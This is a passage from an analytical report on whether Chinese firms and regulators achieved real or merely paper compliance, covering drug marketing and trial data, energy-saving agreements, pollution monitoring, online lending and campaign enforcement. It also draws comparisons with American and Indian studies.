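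In December 2013, after the police investigation began, GSK announced that it would stop paying doctors to speak about its products and stop tying sales representatives' pay to individual sales targets. These changes were expensive, and they reduced both the reason and the opportunity to bribe. They went further than the code, which still allowed speakers' fees. In 2018 GSK partly reversed the ban on paying speakers because it feared losing ground to competitors.

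The state has since tried to give companies stronger reasons to behave well. Since 2020 companies that sell to public hospitals have had to promise not to bribe anyone, and the health insurance authority has rated them on their record in court cases and official penalties. A company with a bad enough rating can't bid for hospital contracts. This is a stronger sanction than any in the RDPAC code, because public hospitals are by far the largest customers. But the rating depends on cases investigators have proved, so a company that bribes without being caught keeps a clean record. Rules from the same year require companies to register their sales representatives on a platform run by a pharmaceutical association and forbid companies from giving them sales targets. But a company can register everyone correctly and still let its staff know how much it expects them to sell.

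In July 2023 ten government departments began a year-long campaign against corruption in healthcare. Investigators detained hospital directors, and organisers postponed medical conferences, including many legitimate ones. A campaign like this makes bribery very risky for a while, but a company that expects it to end can wait. In January 2025 the market regulator published compliance guidelines for drug and device companies. They cover nine areas of risk, including hospitality, consulting fees, donations and outside contractors, and give examples of what to avoid. The guidelines aren't binding, but they make ignorance a poor excuse and, unlike the RDPAC code, they cover domestic companies.

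### The 2025 dispute over generic drug data

Chinese public hospitals buy many generics through national auctions, in which makers compete on price for a guaranteed volume of sales. Winning bids fell by more than half on average between 2018 and 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and by as much as 90 percent in some cases. In one recent round an aspirin tablet cost 0.03 yuan. A generic must pass a "consistency evaluation" (一致性评价), which usually includes a bioequivalence trial, to take part.

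In January 2025 doctors in Shanghai and Beijing complained publicly that some of these cheap drugs didn't work properly. Zheng Minhua, a surgeon in Shanghai, spoke of anaesthetics that didn't put patients to sleep and blood pressure drugs that didn't lower blood pressure. On 24 January Xia Zhimin, a doctor and medical writer, published an article about the trial results posted on the regulator's website. According to RealTime Mandarin, some of 1,988 approved generics had results that matched the original drug's to the last decimal place. Trivium China's *Generic drug scandal undermines faith in regulator* (2025) reports that trials of entirely different drugs also had nearly identical results.

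A volunteer who takes the same pill twice will have slightly different amounts of the drug in the blood each time, so even a perfect copy of the original drug wouldn't produce measurements that match to two decimal places. Somebody had copied numbers, and the dispute was about who had done it and when.

The regulator's drug review centre replied the same day that its staff had made editing errors when preparing the information for publication, which would mean the trials themselves were sound. The centre took the data offline for more than two weeks and posted a corrected version on 10 February. Caixin's *Discrepancies Persist in Generic Drug Approval Data Despite Regulator's Efforts* (2025) reports that new errors soon turned up.

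Outsiders can find some errors of this kind with a calculator. A bioequivalence trial estimates the ratio between the copy's level in the blood and the original's, and gives a 90 percent confidence interval for it, which normally has to lie between 80 and 125 percent. Because statisticians calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, the estimate should equal the square root of the lower limit times the upper limit:

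√(92 × 108.7) ≈ 100

A trial with an interval from 92 to 108.7 percent should therefore have an estimate of about 100 percent. If the published estimate is 105, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The test can't distinguish a typing mistake from an invented result.

A blogger found mismatched confidence intervals for four drugs in the corrected data. A machine-generated summary that Caixin published with its article partly supports the innocent explanation. One manufacturer, Hainan General Sanyo, confirmed that the intervals on the website differed from those it had submitted. In another case, an antibiotic and a hepatitis B drug had identical results. The same contractor had managed both trials, and the companies blamed an outdated template. That error arose before the data reached the regulator, so the review centre's editing can't explain all the errors.

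Hainan General Sanyo's staff also said they had never paid much attention to the published data, as long as the approval came through. Even if every error was innocent, companies and officials had maintained a public database for years without noticing that parts of it were impossible. Publishing the data was still useful, because it let a doctor and a blogger find problems that the people responsible had missed. Settling whether the trials themselves were honest would require the original records, which the regulator hasn't published.

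Correct trial data wouldn't have settled the doctors' separate complaint, because a company makes the pills for its trial once, under close attention. It then has to make millions more at a few hundredths of a yuan each, and may look for cheaper ingredients. The health insurance authority investigated and said in February that the concerns about quality were unsubstantiated, according to The Standard's *China's health regulator defends quality of local generic drugs*. But the authority runs the auctions, and the savings are its main achievement. It also promised random checks on winning bidders and support for hospitals that compare generics with the originals in ordinary use, according to China Daily. Such comparisons would be much better evidence than another review of the paperwork, if hospitals publish the unfavourable results too.

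The drug regulator has become stricter since then. *China Rejects Over 100 Generic Drug Applications Following New Review Standards* (Lin, 2025) reported that the regulator refused 102 generic applications in the first nineteen days of December 2025, twice as many as in all of November, after it drafted tougher review standards. Those refusals affect only new products, and the generics already in hospitals won approval under the older standards.

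## What happened in energy saving, pollution control and online lending?

In 2006 about 1,000 of China's largest energy users began signing agreements with the government to save energy, and nearly all of them later reported success. Researchers found signs that these reports were exaggerated. They also found that the companies had cut their energy use mainly by producing less, while affiliated companies outside the programme produced more. Satellite data confirm that China's emissions of air pollutants fell a great deal, but cast doubt on the figures power plants reported where limits were strictest. Online lenders had a national association, a self-discipline pact and a disclosure website, but by late 2020 none of the lenders was still in business.

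### A thousand energy-saving agreements

China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 called for a 20 percent cut in energy use per unit of GDP. In April 2006 the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, and four other bodies launched a programme for 1,008 industrial companies. Each had used at least as much energy in 2004 as 180,000 tonnes of standard coal contains, and together they used a third of the country's energy.

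*The Challenge of Reducing Energy Consumption of the Top-1000 Largest Industrial Enterprises* (Price, Wang and Yun, 2010) traces the idea to voluntary agreements in industrialised countries, where companies negotiate a target with the government and get help reaching it. China first tried this with two steelmakers in Shandong province, and both cut their energy intensity by at least 9 percent in three years.

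The national programme worked through a chain of contracts. For example, the planning agency signed one with Beijing's city government, which then signed one with each of the ten companies on its territory. Officials could not win promotion unless they met their energy targets, and the heads of state-owned companies that fell short lost their annual awards. A company could also earn 200 to 250 yuan for each tonne it saved per year if it had meters to prove the saving and the project saved at least 10,000 tonnes.

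These agreements were much firmer than the AI pacts. Each company had a numerical target and made its agreement with a government whose officials' careers depended on the result. But the targets were crude, because they were roughly proportional to the energy a company had used in 2004 and made no allowance for how efficient it already was.

Together, the companies were supposed to save 100 million tonnes of coal equivalent. Xinhua's *China's green campaign saves 150m tons of coal* (2011) reports the planning agency's claim that they saved 150 million, but the agency's final evaluation gives about 170 million. The figures may differ because the agency used different baselines or lists of companies. Across the economy, energy use per unit of GDP fell 19.1 percent, just short of the original goal, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Achievements of Energy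 Conservation Targets by Region* (2011).

### Too many companies just reached their targets

The government evaluated 881 of the companies in 2010 and found that only 15 had missed their targets. Karplus, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *Herding Cats*, asked whether such a good result was believable. Local governments had examined the companies' reports and the planning agency had carried out inspections in every province, but no third party had formally verified the savings.

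A company calculated its savings for a year as follows:

savings = this year's output × (last year's energy use per unit − this year's energy use per unit)

This makes it hard to hit a target exactly, because output depends on customers. Suppose a steelmaker has to save 50,000 tonnes of coal equivalent. It plans to make 5 million tonnes of steel and save 0.01 tonnes of coal equivalent per tonne. If orders fall by 5 percent, it will reach only 95 percent of its target, even if it saves as much per tonne as planned. If orders rise by 5 percent, it will reach 105 percent.

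Honest results should therefore be spread fairly smoothly around the target. Karplus and her co-authors grouped the companies by the percentage of the target they had reported, in steps of 2.5 points, and compared the number in each group with the numbers in the groups on either side. Far more companies than expected had reported between 100 and 102.5 percent, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some managers may have honestly eased off once they were sure of reaching the target, but it would have been difficult to finish so precisely. More likely, companies a little below the target adjusted their figures.

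From 2011 the government extended the programme to 16,078 companies and other institutions, and the banking regulator was to withhold loans from those that missed their targets. Companies also faced more regular monitoring. Reported failures then rose sharply, to 9.5 percent of participants in 2012, before falling to 8.4 percent in 2013 and 7.1 percent in 2014. Newcomers weren't the only reason for the rise, since 8.7 percent of 412 companies that took part in both phases also failed in 2012.

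Karplus and colleagues think the worse results reflected more honest reporting. In their model, a company exaggerates when it has a lot to lose by missing the target and little to lose by lying about it. If the penalty for lying rises, some companies admit that they missed. The researchers found no sign of manipulated figures in the second phase, but the test was weaker because the planning agency published savings only for participants that had failed.

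The planning agency published reasons for 803 of the failures. The most common, in 245 cases, was that the participant had refused to cooperate or handed in incomplete data. The agency named the Communist Party's Central Party School among these, even though the school outranks it. Another 34 participants said they were already so efficient that they had little left to save. A power company in the north-eastern city of Jixi described its generators as the most efficient of their type in China, and arranged for a sister plant to take on 22,000 tonnes of its target.

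Large private companies were more likely to miss their targets than large state-owned ones. The state could threaten the careers of managers at its own companies, but a private company that paid much of a city's taxes had bargaining power with local officials.

### Where the production went

Even accurate reports from every company would have missed one of the programme's main effects. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared companies in the first phase with somewhat smaller energy users that joined later. It drew mainly on environmental statistics and industrial surveys, so it didn't have to rely on the savings that companies had reported to the planning agency.

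Energy use at the participating companies fell by 13 to 16 percent relative to non-participants, so the programme clearly changed what they did. But their output also fell, by 10 to 23 percent depending on the method. Their energy efficiency didn't measurably improve relative to non-participants, and the data make a gain of more than about 4 percent unlikely.

Local officials found energy savings hard to monitor, so in practice they gave each company an energy-use quota. A company can meet a quota by running its furnaces less, which is quicker than replacing them.

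Under the programme's formula, a company that made less steel but used the same energy per tonne had saved nothing. Companies could still report large savings because efficiency was improving throughout Chinese industry, including outside the programme. The official estimate of 170 million tonnes assumed that energy use per unit of output would otherwise have stayed the same, so it included improvements that would mostly have happened without the programme.

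Many of the companies belonged to large business groups, which could move production to affiliates that had no quota. Each participating company had on average 2.45 affiliates in the same narrow industry, and the average affiliate was 19.3 percent of its size. After the programme began, those affiliates' output rose by about 12.7 percent compared with similar independent companies:

2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7% ≈ 6 percent of the participating company's output.

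The participating company's own output had fallen by 14.5 percent on the comparable estimate, so its affiliates offset about 41 percent of the loss. Affiliates in other lines of business, which couldn't make the same products, didn't grow, so it's unlikely that business groups of this kind were simply doing well at the time. Unrelated competitors took some of the remaining business.

The measured fall at the participating companies would amount to about 100 million tonnes a year. After subtracting the increases at affiliates and competitors, Chen and her co-authors estimate a net reduction of about 48 million tonnes, or 4 percent of aggregate energy use. They calculate that the reduction was worth its cost only if society values avoiding a tonne of carbon emissions at more than $161. A limit on each business group as a whole, based on public ownership records, would have saved 10 percent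 more energy at the same cost.

Chen and colleagues write that a third party audited the companies' energy use every year, while *Herding Cats* reports no formal third-party check of savings. Both can be true, because an auditor can use meters and fuel bills to confirm how much energy a factory used without working out how much it would have used otherwise. An audit of that factory also would not cover an affiliate that had taken over its orders.

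### Power plants and satellites

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide because coal contains sulphur. Since 2007 the environment ministry has required certain plants to install instruments that continuously measure the gas in their chimneys. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 companies in various industries had to post hourly readings on public websites. Stricter limits for existing coal plants took effect on 1 July 2014. In most regions the maximum fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, but in 47 heavily polluted and populous cities, called "key regions", it fell to 50.

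*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) uses these readings from 256 plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016. Concentrations fell by about 13 percent on average after the deadline. To check the readings, the researchers used a NASA satellite that measures sulphur dioxide in the air. The satellite can't single out one chimney in an industrial district, so they picked 35 plants that each made up at least half of all power plant capacity within 35 kilometres.

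| | Other regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit, in milligrams per cubic metre | 200 | 50 |
| Fall in the plants' own readings | 28 percent | 40 percent |
| Fall in the satellite readings | 19 percent | None |

(The study gives these changes in log points, a logarithmic measure; the table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

The satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other nearby sources, so its readings should fall by less than the plants' own. Outside the key regions, the gap closed when the researchers kept only plants with at least 70 percent of local capacity, with both measures falling by about 24 percent. Those plants seem to have cut their emissions and reported them honestly.

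Plants in the key regions reported the largest improvement, but the satellite data showed none there. The researchers found no evidence that nearby factories had cancelled out the plants' efforts by polluting more. They think some plants may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. Plants in key regions also reported much better compliance after gaps in their data. These gaps lasted 19 days on average, and the plants blamed them on faulty pollution controls. Another possibility is that plants shifted work to dirtier boilers that had no monitor. Every published reading could then be accurate, much as a company could meet its energy quota while its affiliate burned the coal.

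Penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a manager who couldn't meet the new limit had a reason to falsify the readings, even with a fair chance of getting caught.

This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because it comes from very few plants. Judging by the number of monthly readings, only about seven of the 35 were in key regions. Within the margins of error, the satellite data could show a real fall of up to about 17 percent, and the fall in the plants' own readings could be anywhere from 4 to 62 percent. The plants also published their own failures. Across all the plants studied in the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from nearly 100 percent to about half when the new limit took effect.

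Over a longer period, China's air has clearly improved. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter of Anthropogenic Sulfur Dioxide*, another satellite study, estimates that China had almost no control over sulphur dioxide before 2007 but that its measures later eliminated about 80 percent of potential emissions. Satellite data have sometimes supported official figures too. *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* (De Foy, Lu and Streets, 2016) found that nitrogen dioxide over 18 pollution hotspots rose until about 2011 and then fell substantially, in good agreement with the government's annual estimates of nitrogen oxide emissions.

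### When cities stopped handling their own readings

Local governments, like companies, had a reason to report cleaner air, because their leaders' promotion depended partly on the results. Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings from monitoring stations in their cities and send them to the central government, which didn't validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number.

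Public trust in official air-quality data suffered after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began posting its own hourly readings, which were typically higher. From 2012 the central government automated the monitoring network, city by city. Stations sent their data directly to the central government in real time, and an alert went off if readings from neighbouring stations conflicted. The equipment and method for measuring PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide, stayed the same, so any sudden change in reported PM10 had to come from a change in the air or in how people handled the data.

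*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after the exact date each city switched to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. That percentage is relative to the average after automation, which was 99.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and the rise was 35 micrograms (Greenstone and colleagues' 2020 working paper). Relative to the lower levels cities had reported before, the rise was more than half. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump then, so the air hadn't suddenly got dirtier.

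The 654 stations were in 123 cities. The researchers also made separate estimates for 74 cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33 of them. According to the American Economic Association, the estimates were positive in more than 70 percent of the cities, which suggests under-reporting was widespread. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to under-report more.

Some cities switched before their deadline and might have picked a season when the air was getting cleaner, to make the jump less obvious. The researchers therefore also examined cities that switched on the deadline, which had less choice over timing. They also found that online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation. Publicity about pollution probably explains some of the increase, but residents may well have bought too little protection while their cities understated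 the danger.

Automation worked because officials whose careers depended on the numbers no longer controlled them. The power plants' monitors were also automatic, but they were on the plants' own premises, and a plant could have boilers with no monitor.

### The online lenders and their association

Peer-to-peer lending platforms are websites that match lenders with borrowers. The business grew in China from 2007 with hardly any rules specific to it, and by 2015 there were thousands of platforms. Many promised high returns and behaved like banks, pooling investors' money or guaranteeing repayment. The best-known fraud was Ezubao, which took about 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 people, largely for projects that didn't exist. Police arrested its managers around the start of 2016.

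In July 2015 the central bank and nine other government bodies issued guidelines for internet finance. The guidelines made the banking regulator responsible for peer-to-peer lending, but gave the central bank the job of organising a national industry association. The National Internet Finance Association of China opened in March 2016 with more than 400 members, including banks, payment companies and lending platforms. Its first president, Li Dongrong, was a former deputy governor of the central bank. Members signed a self-discipline pact.

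In October 2016 the association issued a disclosure standard for lending platforms with 96 items, 65 of them compulsory for members. The items included a platform's owners, its outstanding loans and the amount overdue. In June 2017 the association opened a public website for the disclosures, where investors could compare platforms.

The overdue figures were of limited use against the most dangerous kind of platform. Suppose a platform owes its investors 110 million yuan, including interest, but borrowers have repaid only 80 million. It can take the missing 30 million from new investors and pay everyone on time. If it also hides the bad loans, it can report that nothing is overdue and look healthier than an honest competitor that reports a few late payments. The deception lasts until new investment slows. To discover it earlier, someone would have to trace the payments through the bank and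 check that the borrowers exist.

The government's interim measures of August 2016 addressed this. Platforms could only act as go-betweens, could not pool funds or guarantee returns, and had to keep customers' money in a bank. They also had to register with local financial offices, but the authorities missed the June 2018 deadline for completing registration. That summer hundreds of platforms failed or stopped paying, and worried investors in other platforms tried to withdraw their money, which caused more failures. By early 2019 official policy was to get most of the remaining platforms to close.

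The banking regulator announced that no platforms were operating by mid-November 2020. A few months earlier its chairman, Guo Shuqing, had said investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan.

The association failed to make the industry safe, but it never had the powers to do so. A platform that didn't want to disclose anything could choose not to join, and one that was expelled could go on taking deposits from the public. The association couldn't freeze an account or close a business. Those powers belonged to the banking regulator, local governments and the police, who were slow to use them. The central bank's sponsorship didn't help much, because another agency supervised the lenders.

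The association still bears some responsibility for how it used the means it had. Led by a former central banker, it published companies' figures on an official-looking website, and some investors probably took a listing as a sign of safety. It could have accepted only figures that an independent auditor had checked against bank records, though fewer platforms might then have joined.

Some platforms shut down because the government wanted the whole business gone, and they repaid their investors, so the closure doesn't prove that every platform was dishonest. No one can say how many would have survived if the authorities had licensed and inspected them from the start, because officials had stopped trying to separate sound lenders from the rest by the time they acted firmly.

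## What separates real compliance from paper compliance?

Companies in the Chinese cases changed their conduct most clearly when someone they didn't control could measure the harm and someone with power acted on the result. When companies faced threats but no honest measurement, often only their paperwork improved. Measuring the harm didn't help either if nobody acted on the result. Sanlu's own test found the melamine, but the people who saw the result kept quiet. A field experiment in India and a study of the American chemical industry broadly support this explanation, but the Chinese evidence for it is weaker than the number of cases suggests.

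### The cases side by side

The last column of the table is a rough judgement, based on how much attention the central government was paying at the time.

| Case and result | Can anyone measure the harm? | Who measured it? | Penalty for lying | What an association stood to lose | Priority for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant formula before 2008: paper | Yes, but the usual test measured nitrogen | Dairies | Little risk until the scandal | Trust in all Chinese milk | Low until the scandal |
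| Infant formula since 2008: mostly real | Yes | Makers test every batch, the state takes samples | Can cost a maker its licence | Trust in all Chinese milk | Very high |
| Cooking oil tankers before 2024: paper | Hardly, once the oil has gone | Nobody consistently | Heavy fines, but little chance of discovery | No visible role | Low until the scandal |
| Drug trial data after the 2015 order: mostly real | Partly, by comparing records | State inspectors | Three-year ban on applications | No visible role | High |
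| Changsheng's vaccines, 2014 to 2018: paper | Partly, by testing samples | The company, with some state tests | Three times the vaccines' value | No visible role | High |
| Drug marketing code and GSK: paper | Hardly, because bribes looked like conference costs | The company | Mild under the code, severe in court | Foreign drug makers' reputation | High during anti-corruption drives |
| Energy agreements, 2006 to 2010: mixed | Energy use, yes; savings, only by estimate | Companies, with checks by officials | Small | No visible role | Very high |
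| Power plants' sulphur dioxide, from 2014: mixed | Yes | Instruments on the plants' premises | Smaller than for exceeding the limit | No visible role | Very high in polluted cities |
| City air readings after automation: mostly real | Yes | Stations reporting directly to the centre | Unclear, but odd readings set off an alert | No visible role | High |
| Online lending until 2020: paper | Yes, with access to bank records | Platforms | Expulsion, or prison for fraud | Its lending members' whole business | Low until failures spread |

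In six of the ten cases, no association visibly helped make companies behave. The cases therefore provide much more evidence about state regulation than about state-guided self-regulation. Where associations had a role, they had a lot to lose but did little to prevent the harm.

One reason is that a whole industry often bears the costs of failing to regulate itself, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusted. Such an association wants to restore trust, and it can try to do so by changing people's opinions instead of companies' conduct. China's dairy association did this when its chairman told reporters that his grandson drank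 Chinese milk.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a company can either comply in earnest, at cost *c*, or produce only the paperwork, at cost *k*. If it fakes compliance, it faces a chance *p* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*. It should comply in earnest when

c < k + pF

If *c* = 20, *k* = 2 and *F* = 100 (illustrative numbers, not taken from any of the cases), faking saves the company 18. So it should comply only if the expected penalty is greater than 18, which means *p* must exceed 18 percent.

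A regulator can lower that threshold to 9 percent by doubling the penalty to 200, but only if the company can pay, which Changsheng couldn't. Making the paperwork harder to fake also lowers the threshold, to 8 percent if *k* rises from 2 to 12. Drug inspectors did this by checking trial records from different sources against each other.

A company gets caught only if someone looks, the check reveals the problem, and whoever finds it acts. If the chances of those steps are 60, 50 and 50 percent, the chance of getting caught, *p*, is their product, only 15 percent, and the company in the example is better off faking compliance. Inspecting more often won't help much if the test measures the wrong thing or the inspector's superiors want the factory to stay open.

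The model leaves out several things. Some managers take pride in their work and would comply even if nobody checked. Others lack the competence to comply, like a farmer who can't produce clean milk at any price he can afford. Political favour can strengthen or weaken the incentive to comply, since officials may reward a company for appearing responsible, or protect it from a penalty because it employs much of the town. The model also treats a company as a single person, although the tanker drivers who skipped the cleaning wouldn't pay the largest fines. It also leaves out the possibility of moving the harm elsewhere, as business groups did when they shifted production to affiliates outside the energy programme.

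### Is a credible threat from the state enough?

The drug trial order is the best evidence that state threats improve compliance. Companies withdrew most of the applications they had vouched for once the regulator began refusing others.

Researchers have studied Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry's main trade association, to see what happens without such a threat. The association started it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s.

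Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but let them decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

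King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox used the emissions reports that factories had to file with the US government for 246 toxic chemicals, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, since large factories normally emit more than small ones.

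Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions. But members improved no faster after 1990 than they had before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

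They advise caution about the claim that membership slowed companies down. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. But this test was weak because it relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme had no visible benefit for its members' emissions. It may have improved things the study didn't measure, such as worker safety.

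King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators run to police themselves. The institute twice gave the government regulator a critical assessment of a plant. The regulator then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and calls the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of government action may not fully explain the institute's success.

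The chemical industry later accepted part of the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued that successful programmes need pressure from activists or a threat of regulation, and usually an impartial check as well, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

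China's energy agreements suggest that a credible threat isn't enough to secure real compliance. Companies faced much harsher punishment for missing targets than for false reporting, and many apparently exaggerated their savings. In the model, only a penalty for faking gives the company a reason to comply in earnest. A penalty for admitting failure weakens that reason by making faking more attractive.

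### Would honest measurement solve the problem?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, high-polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but taking and analysing the required samples cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind. Evidently, auditors often skipped some of the measurements and made up the results.

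Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to new rules for two years, while the others kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
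- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, without warning and usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7 percent of readings for particulate air pollution exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

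Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so dishonest auditors alone don't explain the old system's problem.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, a modest improvement. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically differ from the average.) The dirtiest factories improved most, as one would expect, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

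This is unusually good evidence because factories were assigned to the new rules at random. But every factory in the programme got all four parts of the package, so we can't tell which parts mattered. The package also didn't end the cheating. Auditors working under the new rules still reported 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 percent there. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

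Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories in the sample. So the experiment doesn't show that measurement works without a threat, either. The regulator had those powers over both groups but could use them properly only where the auditors' reports were accurate.

The melamine scandal shows that independent measurement isn't always enough. Dairies tested milk from collecting stations they didn't own and had good reason to reject diluted milk, but the tests measured nitrogen as a proxy for protein, and adding melamine raised the nitrogen level. An independent measurer needs to measure the harm itself, or something a company can't easily improve without reducing the harm.

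### Do fewer, larger companies behave better?

Real compliance is probably more likely in an industry with a few large companies. A few inspectors can visit ten factories often, but not ten thousand. A large company also loses more when its industry has a bad reputation. King and Lenox suggest that DuPont was so big that improving the whole industry's reputation could be worth the cost even if smaller companies contributed nothing. In China, infant formula got safer as the number of producers fell, and Karplus and colleagues found that large power plants met the 2014 limits earlier than small ones, which typically supplied both heat and power.

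However, several of the worst offenders were large companies, including Sanlu and Changsheng. In the United States, larger and better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but members didn't improve faster than non-members.

In the model, industry concentration makes scrutiny more likely because large companies are easier to watch, but it can also make punishment less likely. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, found that before China's central government began regular environmental inspections, companies with more economic influence broke more environmental standards and faced fewer penalties. The overall effect of concentration depends on who punishes violations, because a national regulator can close a city's biggest employer more easily than the city can.

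### Political priority and the trouble with campaigns

Perhaps companies behave well when national leaders care about the issue. This would explain why formula improved so much after 2008, while dirty tankers kept carrying cooking oil for nearly two decades after a local report on them. Political attention can bring money, inspectors and new laws, and can make local officials act against companies they would rather protect.

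The evidence from power plants doesn't fit this explanation well. Satellite data showed no fall in sulphur dioxide in the cities with the strictest limits, where the government presumably cared most. This isn't conclusive, because only a handful of plants were in that group, but high priority can raise the cost of complying as well as the pressure to comply.

Priority also tends to be temporary. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes the usual pattern in China as long periods of lax enforcement followed by short campaigns of harsh enforcement, and notes that Western governments use campaigns too.

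#### Why the effects fade

*Regulating Land and Pollution in China* (van Rooij, 2006) studies a series of such campaigns against polluters, partly through fieldwork around Kunming. In 1996 the authorities reported closing more than 60,000 small polluting businesses within months. According to official figures, 30 percent of these businesses later reopened, and about 15 percent of the larger factories that had installed pollution controls stopped using them after a separate campaign aimed at those factories ended. A reporter found one closed paper mill operating again opposite a police station.

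Van Rooij argues that the campaigns didn't resolve the underlying conflict of interest, because local governments still depended on the factories for jobs and income. When a campaign put them under pressure from above for a few months, they did what the central government could count, and afterwards they acted on their old interests again. Between 2001 and 2004, inspections in the annual campaigns rose from about 142,000 to 470,000, but sanctions rose only from 18,000 to 23,000. Companies may have been breaking fewer rules by then, but Van Rooij finds it more plausible that local officials preferred extra inspections to extra punishments, which would have hurt the local economy.

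In Kunming in 2004, inspectors took almost three months to catch a group of small chemical plants that discharged waste at night. They fined the plants and ordered them to stop production, but weeks after the campaign ended, the plants were running again in broad daylight.

*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) found the same pattern in air monitor data. From December 2015 to late 2017, central inspection teams visited every province in turn, for about a month each. The study used monitors near 973 coal power plants in 89 cities and compared cities under inspection with cities not yet inspected. Sulphur dioxide fell by about 22 to 24 percent (25 to 27 log points) during the visits, then returned to its earlier level within two to three months.

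That was real compliance, because the air itself got cleaner, but it did not last. A power plant can cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by running a scrubber, which removes the gas from its exhaust, but it saves money by switching the scrubber off. Pollution returned soonest at plants that answered to the central government, probably because city officials had little power over companies that outranked them.

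The model gives the same result. Suppose the earlier numbers apply to each month, and the chance of getting caught is 60 percent in the month inspectors are in town and 5 percent in the other eleven. A plant that can switch its scrubber on and off should run it only during the inspection month. Reforms that are expensive to reverse, such as closing a plant for good or registering every formula recipe, should last longer.

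#### Can regular campaigns last?

Studies disagree about whether the effects last. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the first round of central inspections had lasting effects, mainly on sulphur dioxide and PM10 particles. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found no significant reduction in sulphur dioxide, although some other pollutants fell. Karplus and Wu, who found a temporary fall in sulphur dioxide, used monitors near power plants, while the other two studies looked at air quality more broadly, which may explain part of the disagreement.

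*Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* argues that an enforcement campaign can have lasting effects if the central government holds real as well as formal authority over the matter. Its evidence comes from 2014 to 2016, when the environment ministry summoned local leaders to answer for pollution.

Shen and her co-authors reply most directly to van Rooij. They accept that one-off campaigns narrow the compliance gap between influential companies and others only for a short time. But once the central inspections became regular, the gap stayed narrower even between visits. This is compatible with Karplus and Wu's findings, because the government did not announce until December 2017 that the inspections would continue. For most of the period Karplus and Wu studied, a plant manager could reasonably hope never to see the inspectors again.

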